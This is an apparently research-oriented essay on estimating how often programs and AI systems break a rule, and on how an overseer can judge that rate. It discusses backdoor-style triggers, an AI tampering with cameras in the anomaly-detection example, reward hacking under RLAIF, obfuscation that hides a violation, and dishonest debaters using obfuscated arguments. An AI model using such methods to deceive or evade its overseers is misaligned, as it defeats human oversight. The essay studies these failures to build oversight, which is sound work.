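Matolcsi also objects that an AI could have a trigger that no test distribution would include. In an example he credits to Christiano, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution the overseer can write down gives those factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be practically zero. The AI would still misbehave on the day someone published the factors. As with the single bad request among 10^2408, a better estimate of the violation rate doesn't help. ARC acknowledged the problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

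His greatest worry was that low probability estimation might not work at all. At the time, ARC could cite only QLD, which had performed worse than importance sampling, and a mathematical result in a toy setting. He asked how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words that end in a death threat, when there are so many unlikely ways for a story to end that way. The 2026 results on random networks partly answer this by showing that an algorithm can estimate probabilities far too small to sample, but they don't show that it can do so for a trained language model writing 100 words, which is a much harder problem.

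### Detecting the wrong reasons

ARC also hoped to use explanations to judge individual runs. In its standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the overseer sees only what the cameras show. During training, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. If the AI later steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras, they still show it, but for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag a run whose result doesn't have its usual explanation. For the filing program, it could flag a run that outputs a correct location but computes it in a way the explanation doesn't cover.

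In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi argues that nobody knows where to draw the line between usual and unusual reasons for an AI's behaviour. If a robber uses tiny robots to grab a diamond and the AI guarding it shoots them down with its own, the diamond is safe for a very unusual reason, and the method may raise a false alarm. But with a broad notion of "the usual reason", the method would miss a betrayal by an AI that behaved well in training only to gain power later, because such an AI could betray its overseers for the same reason it had always behaved well.

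ARC's proposed remedy relies on incomplete tampering, which tends to make the cameras disagree. If an AI plans to tamper with the cameras and we remove some of its planned actions, the predicted footage might show the diamond on one camera and an empty vault on another. Removing actions from an honest plan should lead at worst to a theft that all the cameras show. But Matolcsi notes that this test fails if the robber tampers with cameras too, because removing half of an honest AI's defences would then also make the cameras disagree. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no fix for it.

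Winer now lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner," so an overseer shouldn't rely on it. He says nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't explain how it would work, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which studies trained networks by other means, has also lowered its ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems where it could measure practical progress. Nanda recommends that more researchers who share the team's goals do the same.

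ARC points out that most research of this kind aims for a partial explanation that people can understand. ARC's explanations only have to work as input to an algorithm, and could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, so a retreat from reverse-engineering doesn't refute ARC's conjecture. But ARC needs an explanation that leaves out nothing important, since missing one connection can make the difference between an estimate of 1 in 25,000 and one of 1 in 500. Nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a large trained network.

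## Estimates from program paths and test runs

For ordinary code, an overseer can sometimes calculate a violation rate by counting inputs, without assuming independence. Each input follows a path through the program, which is the sequence of branches taken. Suppose the filing program, or a check added to it, branches on whether a write is outside the directory. Then either every input on a path breaks the rule or none does, so the overseer only has to find the paths that break it and count the inputs on each.

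### Counting the inputs on each path

Symbolic execution is a standard way to find the paths. A tool runs the program with symbols in place of actual inputs, such as x for the length of the request. At a branch that tests whether x is over 500, it follows both options, recording the condition x > 500 for one and x ≤ 500 for the other. By the end of a path, it has a list of the conditions an input must meet to take that path. It drops any path whose conditions no input can meet.

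In *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*, Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser (2012) calculate the probability of each program path by dividing the number of inputs that meet its conditions by the number of possible inputs. Their first example is a program that takes three whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 and decides what kind of triangle they form. Of the 2,001³ possible inputs, 1,000 form equilateral triangles, so that outcome has a probability of 1.25 × 10^−7. The tool finds this number in seconds, while random testing would need about 8 million runs to find one equilateral triangle.

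The counts can also expose mistakes. On a larger range of numbers, the same program classified 16.7% of inputs as triangles with three different sides, while two correct programs classified 49.9% that way. Geldenhuys and colleagues attribute the difference to arithmetic overflow. A reversed comparison in their printed code is the more likely cause. It makes the program accept three different sides a, b and c only if b is greater than a + c, which is true of one in six random triples, or 16.7%.

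These counts treat all inputs as equally likely. *Reliability Analysis in Symbolic Pathfinder* (Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser, 2013) presents a method that lets the user state how likely different kinds of input are. For a data structure with a known bug in its delete operation, the failure rate over random sequences of five operations varied widely with the share of deletions. It was 0.83% when a quarter of the operations were deletions, 0.54% when additions and deletions were equally common, and 0.11% when three quarters were deletions.

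They also analysed about 1,400 lines of prototype NASA software that decides whether to abort a spacecraft's ascent. The software has 36 input variables and 3,754 paths, of which 432 lead to an abort. With every variable spread evenly over its range, the probability of an abort was about 1.8 in 100 million. The analysis took around 15 seconds. Random testing would have needed about 55 million runs, on average, to see one abort.

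### When some paths are unexplored

Loops are a problem because a program can repeat a loop any number of times, and each number of repeats makes a new path. Filieri and colleagues stop exploring after a fixed number of steps and put the inputs on which the program is still running in a third group, which they call grey. The clean, violating and grey shares always add up to 1.

Suppose the overseer analyses the filing program this way, using a distribution that matches its users' requests. Paths that break the rule account for 0.0002 of the requests, clean paths for 0.9980, and unexplored paths for the remaining 0.0018. The true violation rate is then at least 0.0002, if none of the unexplored requests leads to a violation, and at most 0.0002 + 0.0018 = 0.0020, if all of them do.

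That interval includes 0.001, the rate above which holding a run is better than letting it proceed. Letting every run proceed would lose between 0.2 and 2 per run on average, while holding every run would lose 1. The rate exceeds 0.001 only if more than 44% of the unexplored requests lead to violations. Only about 0.02% of the explored requests do, but the unexplored ones run longest, so they aren't a random sample. A slow counter that overflows could make all of them lead to violations.

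The overseer can check which path's conditions each request meets, let the requests on clean paths proceed, and hold the rest. It then holds only 0.2% of runs, for an average loss of 0.002 per run, and no violation gets through. Further exploration could reduce this loss, though it may not be worth the computing time.

More exploration doesn't always reduce the grey share. One of Filieri and colleagues' examples is a controller that moves an aircraft's flap to a target position while wind pushes against it. The grey share was 12.4% after 10 steps of exploration, 2.3% after 30 and 1.1% after 70. It was still 1.1% after 500 steps, because some combinations of wind and target keep the controller in its loop forever. An overseer who sees the grey share level off like this has a hint, but not proof, that some runs never end.

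### Where counting becomes too expensive

The number of paths can double with every branch. A program that makes 30 unrelated yes-or-no checks on a request has about a billion paths. Each unit of a ReLU network also acts as a branch, since it either passes its input on or outputs 0. A network with 1,000 units therefore has up to 2^1,000 paths.

Programs that do several things at once are harder to analyze, because the order of events matters too. When Filieri and colleagues ran two flap controllers in parallel, the paths filled 4 gigabytes of memory by a depth of 25 steps. They had to limit the depth to 20 steps, where 48% of the inputs were still grey even under the best order of events.

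The counting can also be slow, since it is at least as hard as checking whether any input takes the path. Both papers mainly use a counting program that is fast when the conditions are linear, such as x + 2y ≤ 10, but can't handle a condition that multiplies two inputs. Filieri and colleagues use another tool for those conditions, which may have to enumerate the inputs one by one. Neither approach can handle a path that depends on a cryptographic function like SHA-256.

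Adding up the shares is simple only if the paths don't overlap. Complete paths never overlap, but Geldenhuys and colleagues also wanted the probability of reaching a given line, and an input can reach the same line more than once. An exact answer for n overlapping sets of conditions can require 2^n counts, or about a million for n = 20. The researchers mostly reported the plain sum instead, which can be too high.

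One of their test programs had a known bug that takes at least 14 operations to trigger (13 insertions and a deletion). Their tool couldn't analyse sequences that long, so they fixed the order of the operations and left only the values open. They could do this because they already knew which order caused the bug, but an overseer looking for an unknown violation wouldn't know which order to fix.

### Alarms with probabilities

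Static analysis tools can handle much larger programs by giving up precision. Such a tool reads the code without running it and applies general rules to work out what might happen, such as two parts of the program running at the same time. It raises an alarm wherever the rules allow a violation. The rules ignore many details, so often most of the alarms are false.

In *User-Guided Program Reasoning using Bayesian Inference*, Raghothaman, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) assign a probability to each of these alarms. Their tool, Bingo, gives each rule a probability of being right when it is applied, such as 0.95. An alarm that depends on a long chain of rules therefore gets a lower probability than one that follows from a single step. Bingo uses a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the probability of each fact depends on others) to track which alarms share steps. If a person inspects one alarm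 and finds it false, the shared steps become less probable, and so do the other alarms that rely on them.

The example is a file server in which two threads (parallel parts of the program) may use the same data at the same time. Bingo's top alarm has a probability of 0.398, but it is false because a lock in the code prevents the problem. After a person marks it as false, a second alarm that relies on the same mistaken step drops from 0.324 to 0.030. An unrelated alarm, which is a real bug, stays at 0.279 and moves to the top of the list.

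Raghothaman and colleagues tested Bingo on eight Java programs and eight Android apps. To find all the real bugs, a person using Bingo had to inspect on average 44.2% fewer alarms than with an earlier classification method and 58.5% fewer than in random order. On the file server, the analysis raised 522 alarms, 75 of them real. A Bingo user would have found all 75 after 103 inspections, compared with 368 for the classification method and 520 in random order. But on a program that renders images, the user would have found the last real bug only after inspecting 838 of 958 alarms.

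People make mistakes when they inspect alarms, so Raghothaman and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, the file server's last real bug moved from position 103 to 203, but the position by which the user had found 90% of the bugs moved only from 80 to 98.

These experiments measured whether Bingo ranks the alarms well. An overseer who compares a credence with 0.001 also needs the credence to be accurate, and a good ranking doesn't show that it is.

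The probability attached to an alarm is closer to a credence in the third kind of claim, that some run will break the rule, so it is also not a violation rate. Suppose an alarm about one line of the filing program has a probability of 0.03, and 1% of requests reach that line. Even if a real bug there would cause a violation every time, the credence in a violation on a random request is only 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. For a request that the overseer knows will reach the line, the credence could be as high as 0.03, and the overseer should hold the run.

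### Test runs without a violation

An overseer that can't analyse the code in any of these ways can still test it. Suppose it runs the program safely in isolation on n randomly drawn requests and sees no violation. If the violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. We get a 95% upper bound on p by finding the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

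(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.001. (The overseer has to choose n in advance. Checking after every run and stopping when the result looks good requires a different calculation.)

The bound means that if the rate were above 0.001, there would be less than a 5% chance of 3,000 clean runs. This doesn't make it 95% likely that the rate is below 0.001. To get a credence about the rate, the overseer also needs a prior, which describes how likely it thought each possible rate was before the test.

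Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession uses a prior in which every violation rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n clean runs, the credence in a violation on the next run is 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.00033 for n = 3,000. This credence is an average over all possible rates, and it determines the expected loss. An overseer who trusts Laplace's prior should therefore start letting runs proceed after 999 clean ones, not 3,000.

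But that prior is odd for a program written to obey the rule, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the program is correct. Suppose the overseer instead starts with a 50% credence that the program never breaks the rule, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible violation rates. After n clean runs, its credence that the program can break the rule is 1/(n + 2), and its credence in a violation on the next run is 1/(n + 2)². For n = 3,000, that is about 1 in 9 million instead of 1 in 3,000. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the prior. The rule of three avoids this problem only because it doesn't give a credence.

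Testing works much better when combined with path counting. In the earlier example, the overseer already knows the outcome for all but 0.0018 of the requests, so it can sample test requests only from the rest. The overall violation rate is below 0.001 unless more than 44% of the unexplored requests lead to violations, and six clean runs are enough to rule that out with 95% confidence, because 0.56^6 is about 0.03. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the overall rate is 0.0002 + 0.0018 × 0.001, or about 0.000202. The overseer could then consider letting the unexplored requests proceed.

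*Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, by Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues, also combines the two methods by sampling paths at random when there are too many to go through. None of these methods helps with requests that are unexplored because their runs are too long to finish, since the overseer can't test those either.

### The chance of something new

After 3,000 clean runs each, a program that keeps taking new paths probably has more unseen behavior than one that has done much the same thing every time. The Good–Turing estimator takes this difference into account. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

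The estimator divides the number of paths that exactly one run has taken by the number of runs. If 12 of the filing program's paths have turned up only once in 3,000 runs, the estimated probability that the next run takes a new path is 12/3,000 = 0.004. Let p_i be the probability of path i. The expected number of paths that turn up exactly once in n runs is the sum of n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1) over all paths. Dividing by n gives the sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the probability that run n takes a path that none of the previous n − 1 runs took.

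If no run has broken the rule yet, the first violation must take a new path, because the check at the end will give a different result. The probability of a violation on the next run is therefore at most the probability of a new path. Here the estimate of that probability, 0.004, is a weaker limit than the 0.001 from the rule of three. It would be stronger if only one path had appeared exactly once. The estimate also has its own error and is not a 95% bound.

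The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies the estimator to fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The residual risk is the probability that the next input triggers a bug when none has so far. Fuzzers usually record which pieces of code a run covers instead of its whole path, which causes a problem that *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) aims to fix.

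A single run can cover many new pieces of code. In Lee and Böhme's illustration, the first run of a program covers 23 pieces, each seen once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 23/1, which makes sense as an expected number of new pieces but not as a probability. After 99 runs, the estimate has fallen to 0.04. Run 100 then enters a rarely used part of the program with about 1,000 pieces of code, and the estimate jumps to 10.21.

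Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that covered at least one piece of code that no other run covered. In the illustration, three of the 100 runs did so, which gives an estimate of 0.03. The method comes from Ma and Chao, who developed it for counting characters in Chinese poems, where certain characters tend to occur together.

They tested this by fuzzing eight widely used programs for 24 hours each, 20 times per program, then continuing for another 24 hours to see how often something new turned up. Their median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. Someone who stops testing once the estimate is low enough would waste seven times as much time with Good–Turing as with their method. On four other programs with known bugs, their estimates of the residual risk were 10 to 100 times closer to the truth.

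In one 24-hour test of the font library Freetype2, 425 pieces of code were covered exactly once, by 59 different runs. Over the next equally long series of runs, 58 covered new code, so the new estimate of 59 was almost exactly right and the Good–Turing estimate of 425 was about seven times too high. The method did less well on the image library Libpng. After six hours, the new estimate was nine runs that would cover new code, and only one did.

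For an overseer, though, Good–Turing's errors are mostly in the safer direction, while the new estimates are sometimes slightly too low. After an hour on Freetype2, the prediction was 57 runs and the actual number was 61. When a missed violation is 1,000 times as bad as a hold, the overseer should add a margin to an estimate like this.

### Bias from adaptive testing

All of these methods assume that the test inputs come from a fixed distribution, but most modern fuzzers change the distribution as they run. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and makes small changes to it to produce more inputs, so it gets better at reaching unusual code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias. The probability of finding a particular bug rises during the test, so an estimate based on all the inputs so far is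 too low.

They proposed two kinds of correction. The first restarts the count whenever the fuzzer adds a new input to its collection. The second makes a separate estimate for each input in the collection, based only on that input's variations, and averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer uses each input. The second worked better in their experiments, while the first sometimes still gave estimates that were too low. If an input's variations have produced no result that was seen exactly once, the second method uses 1/(n + 2), the same formula as Laplace's. Lee and Böhme combined it with their own way of counting and reduced the error by up to a factor of ten.

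Adaptive bias also affects estimates of how much code a fuzzer could ever reach. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) write that this bias still prevents accurate estimates.

Even a perfect estimate of residual risk would apply to the fuzzer's next input, not the next user's request. A fuzzer produces strange inputs that users would never send, so its rate of violations could be much higher than theirs. It could also be much lower if users often do something that the fuzzer rarely tries. The fuzzer's rate may be more useful for judging the risk from attackers, who can run fuzzers too. If the residual risk is 1 in 10 million per input, an attacker testing 1,000 inputs per second would find a violation in less than three hours on average. An overseer who stops testing at that point leaves the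 program vulnerable to anyone willing to test for longer.

### Programs that are still running

Sometimes the overseer has only a single unfinished run to judge. Pérez-Acle's program breaks its rule exactly when it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Does a long search without success make it less likely that the program will ever stop?

Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, begin with a toy machine with eight three-bit programs. Two of them stop at step 1, one at step 8, and one each at steps 14, 15 and 16. The other two run forever. After step 5, six programs are still running and four of them will stop, so a randomly chosen one has a 2/3 chance of stopping. After step 16, the chance is 0. Programs of any given length have a similar last step, after which none of those still running will stop. But no algorithm can compute that step for every length,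 because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

Calude and Stay get a cutoff that an algorithm can compute by assuming a probability distribution over times as well as over programs. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability that a program stops after time T shrinks towards 0 as T grows, under any such distribution. With one distribution they propose, this probability falls below 2^(−k) once the program has run for k steps plus a constant. For k = 20, a program still running at that point would have less than a 1 in a million chance of ever stopping.

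This can't be right for real software, which routinely runs for billions of steps and then stops. The tiny probability comes from the assumed distribution of times, not from anything about programs. Calude and Stay defend the assumption by arguing that long running times are rare in a certain sense. There are only 2^N programs of N bits, so they can stop at no more than 2^N different steps, which is fewer than 1 in a million of the first 2^(N+20) steps. Their own proof is more elaborate and uses the fact that a program is a short description of its own running time, while most large numbers have no short description.

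Although few steps are stopping times, every program that is still running could stop later at one of them, as four of the six did on the toy machine.

The cutoffs in this second argument are also far too large to use. For a program of N bits, the cutoff is more than 2^(2N) steps. Calude and Stay report that a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture takes 3,484 bits on one natural machine, so its cutoff is more than 10^2,097 steps. On another machine, a single bit could start the same search, and the cutoff would be tiny even though the search would be no less likely to succeed. Calude and Stay acknowledge this and recommend using an "honest" machine.

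*Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines* (D'Abramo, 2006) uses Bayes' theorem to derive a cutoff of about 2^(k+51) steps for a program of k bits, and includes a counterexample. A program that counts to about 2^1,001 and then stops can be very short, because it only needs the number 1,000 and a few instructions. If it is 200 bits long, its cutoff is about 2^251 steps, but it stops long after that. D'Abramo replies that nobody needs a probability when they can see from the code that the program will stop. That is reasonable for a plain counter, but an overseer might not recognise a counter inside a complicated calculation.

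### Measuring how long programs run

Cristian Calude and Monica Dumitrescu later replaced the assumed distribution of running times with a measured one. Their anytime algorithm can return an answer at any moment, and the answer tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. It first records the running times of a large random sample of programs that stop. If a new program runs longer than nearly all of these, the algorithm classifies the program as one that will probably never stop.

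Lemus, Acuña and colleagues (2021), in *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity*, applied the method to a small programming language. They wanted a cutoff that at most 0.1% of the programs that stop would exceed. To estimate the distribution of running times to within λ, with a probability of at most δ that the sample is misleading, the method needs

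N = ln(1/δ) / (2λ²)

programs. With λ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.001, that is 13,815,511. They drew these from the 123 million programs with a length of up to 9 symbols. None of the sampled programs took more than 9 steps, so they set the cutoff at 9 and ran all 123 million programs up to that point. About 5.8% were still running.

An overseer's credence that a program still running at step 9 will eventually stop could be as high as 0.016, rather than 0.001. The 0.1% limit is a share of the programs that stop, which far outnumber those still running. If 0.1% of the programs that stop did so after the cutoff, they would make up 1.6% of the programs still running at step 9.

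The sample also left out any program that ran for more than 10,000 steps, because Lemus and colleagues could not tell whether it would stop. So a program that stops at step 10,001 could not have influenced the cutoff. The cutoff also applies only to programs of the same length. Some programs of 10 symbols stop after 11 steps, and some of 11 symbols stop after 13.

### No method works for almost all programs

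On optimal machines, which can run any other machine's programs with a fixed number of extra bits, no algorithm that always gives an answer can push its share of wrong answers towards 0 as programs get longer. Laurent Bienvenu, Damien Desfontaines and Alexander Shen studied this question in 2015.

As in Turing's proof, any checker that always answers is wrong about a program built to do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Suppose this program's code takes c bits and any string of padding bits can follow it, which the program reads but otherwise ignores. Then 2^(n−c) of the 2^n programs with n bits are versions of this program, and the checker is wrong about all of them. So the checker is wrong about at least a fraction 2^(−c) of the programs of every length n ≥ c.

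This share may be extremely small (about 10^(−301) if c is 1,000), so the argument doesn't rule out a checker that is right about nearly all random programs. But no checker's share of errors shrinks to zero as programs get longer. Bienvenu and colleagues also proved that on these machines, the share of programs that stop has no limit as program length grows, so an overseer has no stable base rate to start from.

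The answer is different for other machines. In 2006, Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov showed that for Turing machines whose tape has an end on one side, an algorithm can correctly solve the halting problem for a share of programs that approaches 100%, but only because a random program of this kind usually runs off the end of the tape before it does anything complicated.

All of these results are about programs with randomly chosen bits or instructions. The Goldbach search was written deliberately, so an overseer has no reason to expect it to behave like a typical 3,484-bit program.

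The filing program's own running times are a better guide to its future runs. If 3,000 runs on randomly drawn requests all finished within a minute, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.001 on the share of requests that take longer. But once a run passes one minute, the overseer has never seen a run that long, and the 3,000 earlier runs are very little help in predicting what it will do next.

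## Programs and arguments designed to mislead the overseer

Most of the estimates described so far are right on average over some population of programs or requests. They can badly mislead an overseer if somebody picked the program because it gets a favorable estimate.

Suppose a developer generates 100,000 versions of the filing program and wants the fastest one that looks safe. A thousand versions are especially fast because they skip a check, and these write outside the directory on 1% of requests. The overseer's estimator flags 990 of them as dangerous and misses 10, so it is wrong about only 1 in 10,000 versions. But the developer, who may mean no harm, discards every flagged version and keeps the fastest of the rest, which is one of those 10. Letting it run would lose 10 per request on average, ten times as much as holding every run.

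Training a neural network can have the same effect, because training keeps changes that improve the score. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Brown-Cohen and Kenton used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train language models on competition mathematics, rewarding them whenever another language model judged a solution correct. In every setup they tried, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct solutions soon peaked and then fell. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

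Test runs are more reliable. If the overseer draws 3,000 fresh requests after the developer has chosen a version, the rule of three still applies, regardless of how the developer chose, as long as the program can't tell a test from real use. A version with a violation rate of 1% would almost certainly fail. But the developer could keep submitting new versions. A version with a violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing, and if the developer submits 20 of these, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

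Estimates based on a program's structure are easier to mislead, because a hidden connection between two conditions can produce an estimate of 1 in 25,000 when the true rate is 1 in 500, and selection favours programs with such connections. ARC intends to put its estimator under this pressure by training a network until the estimator gives it a low enough chance of causing a catastrophe. ARC's Michael Winer describes the aim of mechanistic estimates as breaking a network into pieces that "can't conspire against you." Checking one neuron at a time would be useless, because any deception would lie in how the neurons interact. The pieces therefore have to be independent of each other as well as simple.

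### Hiding behaviour in finished code

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that any method can do this for every program. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

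Winer describes the guarantee more strongly, as hiding everything about a program except its input-output behaviour. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do that for every program, and proposed indistinguishability as a weaker goal. Most cryptographers believe this goal is achievable, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction that is secure if certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

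Even the weaker guarantee is enough to defeat an overseer who reads the code. Suppose program A never breaks the directory rule. Program B behaves the same as A except on one request, where it writes outside the directory, and nobody can feasibly find that request, even from B's original code. Because of this difference, the guarantee doesn't apply to A and B directly. But if the overseer had a fast test that could tell an obfuscated A from an obfuscated B, it could list all possible requests in order and build a mixed program that acts like B on the first half of the list and like A on the second half.

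The mixed program does exactly what B does if the bad request is in the first half, and exactly what A does otherwise. After obfuscation, the test must therefore treat it like B in the first case and like A in the second, assuming all the programs are padded to the same length. This reveals which half contains the bad request. The overseer could then split that half in two and test again, finding the request among all 10^2408 possible requests in about 8,000 steps. But nobody can feasibly find it, so no such test exists.

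The overseer must therefore have the same credence in "this program never breaks its rule" whether it has A or B. That credence has to come from information outside the finished code, for example who wrote the program, or the original code or a proof of safety that the developer supplies.

This is a worst-case result. Known obfuscators are far too slow for everyday software, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces weights this hard to read. But it does mean that no method that looks only at finished weights can be guaranteed to work on every network.

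### Recording structure during training

ARC's answer is the algorithm mentioned earlier that tracks a network's training. It would record each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights and pass it to the estimator, much as someone who multiplies two large primes can write down the factors, which would be hard to recover from the product alone.

Whenever the network learned a fact, the estimator would have that fact too. Winer gives the example of a chemical that makes refrigerators work better but ruins the ozone layer. If the network had learned this and people had not, the estimator would not count the damage from a plan to produce the chemical unless it had recorded the fact too. Some people have asked Winer whether this amounts to training a second model known to be honest, and he calls that "very loosely correct."

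ARC does not yet have a list of the kinds of structure that training can produce or a good way to encode them. Its best guess is that the record should be some kind of compressed description. The usual measure of compression is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A random string has very high Kolmogorov complexity, even though the only important fact about it is that it is random. ARC is therefore more interested in sophistication, which leaves out the random details. Sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member.

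Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program with the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all its weights. But an estimator would have to repeat the whole training to learn anything from that program. Winer suggests the record could be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. He describes this part of the agenda as full of half-baked thoughts.

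Even if ARC succeeds, the overseer will need a record of the training. Someone who downloads a finished network, or buys the filing program from a company that keeps its training secret, doesn't have that record.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

An overseer without the time to analyse a program could ask one AI system to argue that the program is safe and another to look for mistakes in the argument. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. One debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks a subclaim to challenge, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The person only has to check one path through an argument that may be very long.

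This works if the opponent can find the false subclaim. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know there is a mistake but neither knows where it is.

Factoring is the simplest example. Let x be the product of two large primes. Both debaters know that x is composite, because a fast test such as Miller–Rabin shows this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The honest debater picks one to challenge, and that interval is divided again in the next round. If it could reliably pick the false claim in every round, it could factor x, so it has to guess. After three rounds,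 it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having picked the false claim every time, and for RSA-2048 it would need about 300 rounds to get down to a single number. The judge therefore sees the dishonest debater defend a true claim in nearly every debate.

Barnes and Christiano don't think that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about the primality test is much easier than factoring, so if nobody finds a mistake in the proof, it probably has none. They were more worried by debates about physics problems. The judges had passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer to every physics question they had studied. The honest arguments were also long, and an error in any of many steps could have undermined them. To favour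 the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step.

They concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument therefore has to be either small or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the false subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. One AI system, the prover, splits claims into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only assigns credences to them. The prover then has to point to a wrong credence and state whether it is too high or too low.

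The protocol has d rounds of splitting, with q subclaims in each, and a number ρ that limits how sensitive the prover's argument may be. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. The prover receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches its own answer.
2. In each round, from k = d down to k = 1, the prover states whether the estimator's probability p for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
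3. The estimator assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and a rule agreed in advance determines whether the current claim would then be true (v = 1) or false (v = 0).
4. The prover receives (v − p)/ρ^k if it answered "too low", (p − v)/ρ^k if it answered "too high", and nothing if it answered "about right".
5. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.
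6. After the last split, the prover again states whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high. A person judges the chosen subclaim, and the prover receives v − p or p − v, with v now set by the person's verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the prover can win at most 1/256 at the start, then 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 in the three rounds, and 1 at the end.

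In the factoring example, the estimator gives a probability of 0 that x is prime. After the prover names its ten intervals, the estimator assigns a credence of 1/10 to each claim's being the false one. Under these credences exactly one claim is false, so x is still certainly composite. The estimator is consistent with its earlier answer, and the prover wins nothing from the comparison. (If the estimator had treated the ten claims as independent, they would all have been true with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, and the prover could have profited from the inconsistency.)

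Each claim that an interval contains no factor now has probability 0.9. Suppose a person could judge these claims directly. If the prover picks one and answers "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of 0. "Too high" also averages 0. To do better, the prover would need information about where the factor is, and it has none. If it splits an interval into ten more, the estimator gives each new claim a 1/100 chance of being false, and the prover's average gain is still 0.

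### What each side can guarantee

An honest prover must also be able to win, which depends on the argument's stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, whenever the estimator's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the implied probability for the main claim is within ρε of the truth, however the estimator's errors are correlated.

The protocol's first guarantee is completeness. If the prover is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and splits claims in a ρ-stable way, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. To see why, let e_d be the error in the estimator's first probability. Let e_(k−1) be the largest error among the subclaims in round k, and suppose the prover always picks the subclaim with that error. Its expected payoff is then at least

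(1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1) + Σ (e_k − ρe_(k−1))/ρ^k + e_0,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to d. Nearly everything cancels, because what the estimator saves in one round by having errors in the subclaims, it loses in the next. What remains is

1/ρ^(d+1) + e_d × (1/ρ^d − 1/ρ^(d+1)).

For ρ = 4 and d = 3, the first term is 1/256, or about 0.004. An estimator that starts with an error of 0.8 must give the prover at least 0.013, so it does best by being honest.

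The second guarantee is soundness. For any prover strategy and any margin η above 0, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff below

(the share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

This holds even if the argument is unstable or contains subclaims nobody can answer. The estimator's credences are outcome indistinguishable from the truth for any test the prover could carry out, so the prover can't reliably find a credence that it knows is too high or too low. In the example, a prover that is right about half the questions gets at most 1/512 + η on average, compared with at least 1/256 for an honest prover.

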